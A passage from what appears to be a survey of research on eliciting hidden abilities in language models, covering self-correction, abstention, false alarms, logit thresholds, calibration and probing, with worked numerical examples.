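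Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning datasets contains no word that signals a correction, such as "wait" or "however", because people prefer polished answers to answers that go wrong and recover. A model trained on these datasets therefore gets few examples of replies that correct themselves. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. This fits the finding that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, so the 64.5% figure describes a kind of model that is no longer at the frontier.

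Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, place more emphasis on the label attached to the error. They planted a wrong claim in a model's private reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In some versions, they also repeated the claim verbatim, labeled as a user message, tool output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective label significantly raised the share of explicit corrections, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

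Repeating the claim might have helped simply by drawing attention to it. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, which added only about 7 points. They also wrapped it in plain brackets or a meaningless tag. Qwen2.5-72B's correction rate on maths problems was 17% with the audit instruction alone, 33 to 40% with these neutral wrappers and 70% with the memory label. Drawing attention to the claim therefore explains part of the gain, and the label adds a good deal more.

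Chen and colleagues think that models can check a claim in their own reasoning but have no practised way of singling it out and rejecting it. They argue that "Wait" is incidental, because a user message containing the bare claim worked about as well as one that began with "Wait". That comparison doesn't really test Tsui's result, because Tsui put the word in the model's own text, where it makes the model itself start to object, while Chen and colleagues put it in a user message.

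Tsui counts correct final answers, while Chen and colleagues count only replies that identify the wrong claim and reject it. They found that models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, and that relabelling made no significant difference when they scored final answers instead. In their study, relabelling therefore brought out something closer to a willingness to report errors than an ability to find them. Each of Chen and colleagues' settings also has only 30 problems, chosen because the model had failed to correct the error unprompted, so the gains don't show how often relabelling would help in ordinary use.

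A third explanation is mathematical. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, treat an error as a small disturbance that passes through a model's internal state step by step. If J₁, …, J_T describe what each step does to a small disturbance, the product

F = J₁ · J₂ · … · J_T

describes the overall effect. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If F acts repeatedly, disturbances die away when ρ is below 1, while some can persist or grow when it isn't. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, and that a word like "Wait" triggers self-correction when its relative effect on the internal state is greater than

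κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

However, the theory predicts a blind spot only when ρ is at least 1, and κ* is then zero or negative, so any word would pass the threshold. Petrova and Vejsiu themselves call the threshold vacuous in that case. To account for "Wait", they set ρ to 0.95, which gives a threshold of 0.026, well below the 0.243 they estimate for "Wait". But at 0.95, their theory predicts no blind spot to remove. They also derive κ* as an upper limit in the proof but then state it as a lower one. They do report that models with higher values of ρ have larger blind spots, but those models were also trained differently, so Tsui's simpler explanation predicts the same pattern.

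People can use the effect without knowing its cause. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having a model review its output in a fresh session, where the text is presented as someone else's work. It also notes that asking models to correct themselves sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones, a problem that a benchmark made up entirely of errors can't detect.

### Telling the model to be careful

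Both designs so far require the researcher to know where the error is, but a general instruction doesn't, which makes it closer to what a developer could use. Most of the research concerns abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail. In a typical question, a user says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without giving the dog's weight. None of the 20 models tested, all now superseded, abstained reliably across the datasets, and larger models were hardly better than small ones.

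Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't report it.

Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt that described the situations in which a model should abstain. The prompt raised recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained, for both ordinary and reasoning models. Precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, didn't fall significantly. They still conclude that the prompt doesn't fix a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty."

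Their own result suggests the opposite, at least for the questions on which the prompt worked. If the prompt only made the model more cautious in general, the extra abstentions would fall on answerable questions too, and precision would normally drop. Suppose a model abstains on 40 of 100 unanswerable questions and 4 of 100 answerable ones, and a prompt doubles both numbers. Precision stays at 91% even though false alarms have doubled, and the model separates the two groups much better than before. So stable precision with higher recall is evidence of an ability that the model wasn't using.

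The researchers' conclusion still has some support. Their prompt listed the kinds of question that call for abstention, so they had done some of the recognising for the models, and many failures remained. *AbstentionBench* therefore supports a mixed diagnosis, in which models had some ability to recognise unanswerable questions but used only part of it.

Later benchmarks try to separate these parts. *EARS* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should decline tasks, describes RefusalBench and ConfuseBench. RefusalBench alters the wording of answerable questions in controlled ways to introduce uncertainty. ConfuseBench tests whether models can identify the source of uncertainty, which they struggle to do. The general problem persists in more capable models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) cites large recent evaluations in which abstention remains poor across many kinds of unanswerable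 question.

### When the prompt makes the model doubt everything

Suppose a researcher has 100 conversations that contain a contradiction and 100 that don't. With an ordinary prompt, a model points out the contradiction in 20 of the first group and reports a false contradiction in 2 of the second. When the researcher adds an instruction to look carefully for inconsistencies, the model catches 80 of the contradictions but also reports false ones in 60 of the consistent conversations.

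| | Detection | False alarms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Added instruction | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Detection quadruples, but the difference between detection and false alarms moves by only 2 points. Nearly all of the change comes from the model reporting contradictions more often whether or not they are there. Someone who tested only the contradictory conversations would miss this and conclude that the model had been able to find contradictions all along.

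The result is slightly worse than it looks. Suppose the model has an internal score for how contradictory each conversation seems, the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and the model reports a contradiction when the score passes some threshold. A model that starts at 20% detection and 2% false alarms, and only lowers its threshold, should reach 80% detection with about 36% false alarms. That 44-point difference would be real evidence of an unexercised ability, because the model could have separated the groups all along. With 60% false alarms, the instruction seems to have made the model worse at telling the groups apart. Examples in the prompt can also shift a model's threshold, and seeing such shifts properly requires the model's output probabilities.

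Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) had already used this subtraction in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. They gave models questions about invented concepts and false premises, along with answerable controls. GPT-4, the best of the models, refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones, for a score of 53 points.

Something close to the made-up case has happened with a fairly recent model. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) studied methods that tell a model to find and check the assumptions in a question in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. Models that just answered the question seldom rejected a false assumption, but when they had to judge the assumptions directly, they rejected nearly all of the false ones. Their judgments of the true assumptions make this weaker evidence of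 an unexercised ability than it first appears.

On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of false assumptions but also 67% of true ones, a difference of 26 points. With reasoning switched on, it rejected 98% of the false ones and 78% of the true ones, narrowing the difference to 20 points. It did much better on simple facts from Wikidata, rejecting 92% of false assumptions and 26% of true ones. The direct question therefore brought out a real ability on simple facts, but on cancer it mostly brought out a tendency to reject assumptions whether or not they were true. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models rejecting whatever they can't verify. A model that treated "unproven" and "false" as separate answers might therefore do better than we would expect from these figures.

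False alarms matter more because most questions are sound. Wang and colleagues checked 100 real user questions and found a false premise in about 13% of them. If contradictions were equally common in the made-up example, then among 1,000 conversations the ordinary prompt would produce about 26 correct warnings and 17 false ones, while the added instruction would produce 104 correct warnings and 522 false ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted their own scores this way, simply answering the question beat every method designed to catch false premises.

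### More reasoning as a rival explanation

An instruction to check something usually makes a model write more before it answers, and the extra computation may be the cause of any improvement. A model that succeeds only after 500 words of reasoning has the ability under those conditions. But a researcher would be wrong to credit the wording of the instruction, and a developer who copied it into a system that allows only short answers would not get the same improvement.

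Extra reasoning doesn't always help, either. In Sathyanathan and colleagues' study, it raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but it made one small model, Qwen 3 8B, less likely to affirm true claims. The share of true claims that the model affirmed fell from 77 to 70%, while the share of false claims that it disputed rose from 55 to 67%. In *AbstentionBench*, letting a reasoning model think for longer improved its answers to answerable questions but left abstention the same or worse. Researchers can test this explanation by comparing prompts that lead to equally long reasoning, or by adding reasoning without the instruction. Chen and colleagues did the latter with three established methods that make a model recheck its work, and none of them matched relabelling on the models that had room to improve.

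### Matched items, placebos and several wordings

Because of these problems, each flawed item needs a matched control. For the family holiday, the control could be the same conversation without the children, so that the jazz show is a good suggestion. The researcher then reports detection and false alarms separately for every prompt.

A placebo instruction resembles the real instruction in length and form but lacks the content that is supposed to matter. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that weren't there. The placebo was about as long but only asked the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation. Both changed the model's internal activity, but only the real reminder substantially increased the activity associated with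 analysis and causal reasoning.

Comparing a prompt with a placebo, such as irrelevant text, can overturn a result. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested small models trained on French by putting French–English vocabulary before English test questions. Scores rose by 5 to 9 points on three tasks, but part of the gain came from a simultaneous change in the answer format. With the format held constant, relevant vocabulary added 2.33 points and unrelated vocabulary added 2.60. The choice of words made no difference, and any block of text in that position would apparently have had the same effect.

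Placebo prompts need careful design, because one that harms performance makes the real instruction look better than it is. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), which studied whether small models can use error messages to repair code, used two placebos. One kept the structure of the real prompt without its content, and the other contained a realistic error from a different problem. In the pilot, the first placebo accidentally destroyed the task itself, and the researchers had to replace it.

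If a placebo prompt works as well as an instruction to be careful, the model has still succeeded without any change to its weights. If it also passed the matched controls, it already had the ability. The placebo result rules out only the claim that the instruction's call for care brought the ability out.

Finally, the result should hold for several wordings of the prompt. Chen and colleagues repeated their comparison on Qwen2.5-72B using five versions of the audit instruction with much the same meaning. The gain from the memory label ranged from 7 to 53 points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant. If they had tested only the wording that produced the smallest gain, they might have reported that the label hardly mattered.

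A prompt that fails to elicit an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it. When Chen and colleagues also warned the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors, explicit corrections fell from 17% to 3%. When they warned it that its arithmetic might be wrong, corrections fell to 0%. A researcher who had tried only these warnings could easily have concluded that the model couldn't identify the error, although it did so 70% of the time when the same claim appeared under a different label.

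## Evidence from the model's output probabilities

A model's answer to a prompt does not show the probabilities it assigned to other possible answers. Researchers who can read those probabilities can check whether the model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, even when every prompt they have tried produces a bad answer.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways of measuring what a model has learned about English. In the direct method, the researcher gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "The keys to the cabinet", and compares the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. In the prompting method, the researcher asks the model which word is most likely to come next. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both ways, but the six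 models tested, all long out of date, didn't. The direct method nearly always gave better results, and the two methods agreed less the further the task was from plain next-word prediction.

The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that when a language model fails, the failure reflects a lack of competence, because extra time doesn't help the model the way it helps a person. Hu and Levy reply that a model can have the relevant information in its probabilities and still be unable to report it when asked, as the earlier test on "every child has studied" suggests.

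Their direct method works because models learn to predict the next word, and grammar affects which word comes next. There is no such direct measure of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The researcher still has to ask the model, but can look at the probabilities of YES and NO instead of only the answer.

### A model that answers YES every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, did this with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model (0.6 billion weights). They gave it a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually from positive to negative or the reverse.

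The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Listing the options in the other order made no difference.

The logit margin, the score for YES minus the score for NO, was positive for every conclusion. But it tended to be higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887, where 0.5 is chance. A probe of the model's activations did better, with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures that were not in its training data.

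The answers showed none of this because of the threshold offset. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point where the answer changes from YES to NO. If the margins were normally distributed, only about two in a million would fall below zero, so even one NO would be very unlikely in 1,200 questions.

The scores may partly reflect plausibility rather than logic, since a negated sentence can look odd whatever the premises are. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817. The premises mattered much more when the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence with the same words in different roles. In that case, the probe reached 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. They ran this control only on the probe, so it's unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 reflects logic.

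### Moving the threshold

If a misplaced threshold is the problem, moving it should correct most of the errors. Villuri and colleagues had the model answer YES only when its margin exceeded some value τ, rather than zero. They chose τ using 29 of the 30 logical structures in their data, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The best value was about 2.93, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Moving a threshold can't change the order of the margins, so the information behind this gain was already in the model's scores.

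Setting τ to the median margin worked equally well and needed no answer key, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid, which nobody would know in ordinary use. When flawed items are rarer, as false premises are in real questions, false alarms matter more and a different threshold would work better.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect as the correction. Villuri and colleagues compared the margins for the same 1,120 questions with and without the examples. With them, the average margin fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose from 50% to 82%. The AUROC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The model therefore learned little from the examples about telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. The examples mainly shifted its scores to a range in which it could give either answer. The order of individual questions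 changed somewhat (rank correlation 0.79), but with little net benefit.

Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90%, which no threshold on the original margins could achieve. The model probably worked out something it hadn't before, consistent with the earlier discussion of extra reasoning.

The offset also varies with the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested five models with different phrasings, answer words and option orders. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond about two standard deviations. Arithmetic guarantees some relation of this kind. It is more informative that each model's AUROC varied two to eight times less than its accuracy, so most of the effect of wording came from the threshold. A developer would therefore have to refit τ for each prompt. When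 Villuri and colleagues reused a threshold with a phrasing whose offset differed by two standard deviations, accuracy was only 63 to 75%.

### A verdict that the output doesn't use, or no verdict at all

Comparing the margin with a probe gives a more general diagnosis. If the answers are at chance but the margin ranks the items well, the threshold is wrong and moving it should help. If the probe ranks them well but the margin is near 0.5, the network has computed a verdict that doesn't reach its output, and nobody can recover it without access to the activations. If both are near 0.5, the verdict is absent, or at least a simple probe can't find it. For the 0.6B model on logic, the wrong threshold was by far the largest problem. The probe also scored 0.076 higher than the margin, so a little of the verdict was lost at the output.

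A method that always finds hidden knowledge can't show whether a model has any, so Villuri and colleagues built a task on which the small model should have none. An ant starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The model has to judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone didn't indicate whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored 0.500.

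The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The results on these shorter paths come closest to showing a verdict that the network computes but doesn't output, although even the probe was far from perfect.

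The comparison shows only what the network has computed by the time it answers, so an absent verdict doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. The model had to answer at once, and it might be able to follow the ant over six moves if it could write down each position.

Larger models in the same family had little trouble with the logic questions:

| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
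| Accuracy, answering freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, choosing between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

By 4B the threshold was about right, and correcting it gained nothing. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model when answering freely, mostly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO, rather than because of errors in logic. Reading its answers from the margins avoided this problem. At 8B the probe's lead over the margin shrank to 0.008, so the output scores contain nearly all the information a probe could find.

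Preference training doesn't seem to have caused the offset. The 0.6B base model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the 4B base model had almost none.

The study uses synthetic English problems and models of at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. It also depends on a strict YES-or-NO format. When the models had to write conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. Access to output probabilities is also limited. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users get the probability of any token they chose from one of its models. Villuri and colleagues show clearly how a threshold can hide an ability, but they don't show how often this happens in the models most people use.

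### When the scores run the wrong way

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the scores run in the wrong direction, a problem that no choice of threshold can cause or fix. Villuri and colleagues saw this when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it separated the two kinds of conclusion almost perfectly but with the letters swapped.

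*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) raises an objection to the threshold account. Laubrock asked six small models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and compared the scores for the two answers. On newspaper articles, the scores of Qwen3-8B after post-training were equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.24, meaning that the model leaned more towards "AI" for articles by a human journalist than for the AI versions. Yet probes separated the two kinds of article in every model, with an AUROC of roughly 0.88 or more.

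On a second set of texts, short chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although in those messages these features were signs of human writing. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt reliably improved the ranking in 8 of 11 cases. Laubrock concludes that the models could tell the texts apart but were partly wrong about which features go with which label.

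But knowing which features mark AI writing is arguably most of the ability to recognise it, and labelled examples supply some of that knowledge, as does a probe trained on labelled texts. A probe trained on the newspaper articles even ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The models evidently represented the style of each text, but this is weak evidence that they had an unexercised ability to identify who wrote it.

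Laubrock's results support the idea that prompts mainly move thresholds. He told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move in both directions, the threshold shifted reliably every time, while the ranking changed reliably in only three. But the shift was rarely the right size. If the margin were a well-formed estimate of the log-odds, it should rise by ln 16, or about 2.77, from the 20% prompt to the 80% prompt. It moved by 0.18 to 1.40 in the base models and by 3.67 to 10.93 in five of the six post-trained models. So a margin that ranks texts well may still be a poor guide to how probable the answer is.

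### Splitting a calibration error into parts

The same distinction applies when a model's output includes a confidence percentage. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence p, and suppose that a fraction q of them are correct. Their average squared error is

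q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right disappears when the confidence matches the accuracy. The second remains whatever the model states, and it is small only if nearly all of these answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Adding up over groups of answers with different levels of confidence, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

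where wₖ is the share of answers in group k and ȳ is the overall accuracy. The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty, a split that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits to a 1973 paper by Murphy. Despite its name, reliability measures error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers were right.

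Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A always gives 95% confidence. Model B gives 99% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 of them right. It gives 90% on the other 50 and gets 15 right. Their average confidence is almost the same, and both are badly overconfident.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.1225 | 0.184 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
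| Brier score | 0.3625 | 0.334 |
| Brier score after rescaling | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Model A's reliability is (0.95 − 0.6)² = 0.1225, and its resolution is zero because it has only one group. Model B's reliability is worse, at half of (0.99 − 0.9)² plus half of (0.9 − 0.3)², or about 0.184. But its two groups have accuracies of 90% and 30%, each 30 points from the overall 60%, so its resolution is 0.3² = 0.09.

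A developer can rescale the confidence by replacing each stated value with the model's accuracy on the answers given that value. Model A's 95% becomes 60%. Model B's 99% becomes 90%, and its 90% becomes 30%. This removes the reliability error if the same accuracies hold on new questions. Model B can now warn a user about the half of its answers that get 30%. Model A gives 60% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) makes the same point about any classifier that always predicts the base rate.

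Poor reliability is therefore much like a threshold offset. The information is present but on the wrong scale, and rescaling can correct this without changing the model. Rescaling can't fix low resolution, because identical values stay identical after rescaling. Calibration error alone doesn't distinguish the two problems. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that models differed in sensitivity and bias in ways that calibration error alone did not reveal.

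However, Model A's low resolution shows only that its stated confidence lacks the information, which the model might still have elsewhere. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the stated confidence of reasoning models had a large reliability error and low resolution, while a probe of the same models had almost no reliability error and higher resolution. Rescaling the stated confidence could not have recovered all the information the probe found, so a developer might instead try training the model to report it. Asking a different kind of question may also elicit more of this information. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models used the whole scale when rating the effort a task required, but varied their confidence ratings much less. A wider spread of ratings helps only if it tracks accuracy.

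### Confidence in a question and confidence in an answer

Most calibration studies compare a model's confidence with whether one particular answer is right. But a model that picks its tokens partly at random may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a single answer is little evidence of what the model can do. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead propose capability calibration, which compares a model's confidence about a question with μ, the share of attempts it would get right if it answered the question indefinitely many times. They estimate μ from 100 attempts.

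If a model gets a question right 70% of the time and gives a confidence of 0.7, its capability error is (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0. The same confidence has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 when scored against single answers. This 0.21 is the variance of the outcome, μ(1 − μ), where μ is the probability that the model answers correctly. Yang and colleagues prove that the two kinds of Brier score always differ by the average of this variance.

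An estimate of μ can be used to predict how much repeated attempts will help. A model that is right 30% of the time has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of being right at least once in four independent attempts, but someone who saw only one wrong answer might conclude that it couldn't do the task. When Yang and colleagues predicted success over many attempts at maths problems, using a probe trained to estimate μ usually worked better than knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right.

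They also tested how well small and medium-sized models could estimate μ themselves. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, had a capability Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.28 expected from random numbers. Rescaling reduced it to 0.13, so most of the error came from the scale. gpt-oss-20b's confidence was already good on the same problems, with a score of 0.058.

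However, a large improvement after rescaling doesn't guarantee much resolution. When a model gets few questions right, rescaling can produce a low score by turning every confidence into the same small number. Comparison with a probe is more informative. On general-knowledge questions, Olmo-3-7B's stated confidence scored 0.27 before rescaling and 0.18 after, while a probe scored 0.11. The model's activations held information about which questions it could answer, and its stated confidence didn't convey all of that information.

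### Whether stated probabilities guide a model's choices

A model's stated probabilities could be accurate but have no effect on how it acts. Developers then couldn't use them to predict or explain what the model does.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing a model's preferences. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives 40% for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the disease more often in those who have it. This shouldn't happen if its decisions were based only on the 40%, so they must be drawing on information that the stated probability left out.

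All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed the test, though often mildly. Knowing the patient's true condition improved predictions of the model's decision by between 0 and 23%, and in all but one of the combinations, the models diagnosed the disease more readily as their stated probability rose. Some of the failures may also reflect random error in the stated probabilities, which varied by about 10 percentage points when Yamin and colleagues repeated the question. If a model has a stable estimate but reports it with random error, the true condition will help to predict its decision even if the estimate fully determines that decision.

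*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski et al., 2025) found larger gaps when models bet on future events. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it when the market price implies 50%. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models tested bet against it more often than not. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a coin toss, so they weren't just bad at betting.

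But the prompt also gave the market's probability and stressed that the market was fair. A sensible forecaster might then adopt the market's estimate, which would leave no reason to prefer either side. The bets may therefore reflect models revising their beliefs as well as ignoring them. Pal and colleagues also report that, when they took beliefs from output probabilities, better-calibrated models tended to bet less consistently, but with seven models this is weak evidence.

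Abstention gives a simpler test. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering with confidence c is worthwhile on average only if c − (1 − c)λ is at least zero, which means that

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident. But the models kept answering nearly every question as the penalty rose to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-5 Mini gave an average confidence of 67%, but at penalties of 10 or more its decisions matched the rule only 26% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

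Wang and colleagues then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and all ten models improved. The researchers take this as evidence that the models had useful confidence signals but didn't use them. The evidence from this exam is weaker than it looks, because a model that always abstained would have scored zero, and none of the ten reached zero even with the rule. Much of the gain could have come from answering less often.

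Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than other factors they considered, such as the question's topic. They also manipulated the internal confidence signal directly in one model. As expected, raising the signal made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more.

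These two results are largely compatible. A model can abstain on the questions it is least sure of and still put its threshold in the wrong place. The penalty experiment required models to work out the right threshold from λ, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told models in their second round that it was "better to be safe than sorry". They also left out a fifth model because it abstained on only 4% of questions, which is the behaviour Wang and colleagues describe.

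Changing that cautious wording affected the threshold much as it did in the logic task. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), replacing it with a neutral prompt reduced GPT-4o's abstentions on one set of factual questions from 72% to 35%. Under both prompts, all the models tested abstained more often on questions they would have answered wrong. So they had some ability to identify questions they couldn't answer, and the wording largely determined how often they used it.

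The same study found that stated confidence usually tracked whether a model answered or abstained more closely than whether its answer was right. A stated 90% may therefore partly reflect the model's readiness to answer, which could be one reason stated confidence has low resolution even when a probe can find better information inside the model.

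## Evidence from internal probes and steering

A model's activations may separate true claims from false ones even when its output scores don't, so researchers also study the activations with probes and steering.

### How a linear probe works

To train a probe, researchers need examples with known labels, such as 500 replies in which a model gives in to a mistaken user and 500 in which it holds its ground. They run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B this gives a vector h of 4,096 numbers. The probe converts the vector into a probability,

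p = σ(w · h + b)

where w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant and σ is the usual S-shaped function. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The language model's own weights don't change.

With 4,096 inputs, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, including a random one, so its score on the training examples means very little. Researchers therefore test it on held-out examples, preferably ones that differ from the training set in topic or structure.

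Suppose a model answers false-premise questions without objecting to the premise, but a linear probe on its activations separates them from sound questions with an AUROC of 0.95. The activations then contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of question, which is some evidence that the model isn't missing the ability to tell them apart. But the model may not use this information, and the probe may rely on a feature that merely tends to accompany false premises. A low score is even harder to interpret, because nonlinear probes sometimes recover structure that linear ones miss (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

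### Early claims of hidden factual knowledge

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) was an early paper to claim that models encode right answers while stating wrong ones. The researchers let four models, all now outdated, answer questions freely, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes' performance depended heavily on which token they read. On general-knowledge questions, a probe of Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85 at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, but only 0.71 at the end of the reply. The best measure based on output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75.

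Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where the model usually repeated the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. However, when they applied a probe to a different kind of task, it rarely did better than the output probabilities alone, so the probes were not measuring a general signal of truth.

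A probe that compares answers to different questions may only be recognising which questions are hard. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoided this by comparing answers to the same question. They paired every correct answer with every incorrect one and defined knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Candidate answers can be scored externally, using the model's output probabilities, or internally, using a probe. In one example, Gemma-2-9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses"), which gives eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring the answers by their probabilities ranked the correct one higher in three of the eight pairs and put "BMW" first overall. Asking the model whether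 each candidate was true, and using the probability of "True" as the score, ranked five pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

Gekhman and colleagues did this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, the internal K was 40% higher than the best external K in relative terms, equivalent to ranking 70% of pairs correctly instead of 50%. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama-3-8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

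The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on about 2,000 questions about the same four relations, while the external scores had no training. But this advantage doesn't easily explain the probe's results on answers that the model never produced. The probe's correct training examples were answers that the model had picked as its first choice, so a probe that relied on a shortcut would more likely have learned to prefer probable answers. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

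Later work found similar gaps on other tasks, though not all. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to find the correct option were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) found that, for open models, probing beat prompting on rhetorical analogies, but both did badly on analogies between stories. Better results from probing suggest an unexercised ability, while poor results from both methods are what one would expect if the ability were missing.

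### What else a probe might be reading

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. In a control task, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model had no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them has presumably memorised them. The probe's selectivity is

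selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

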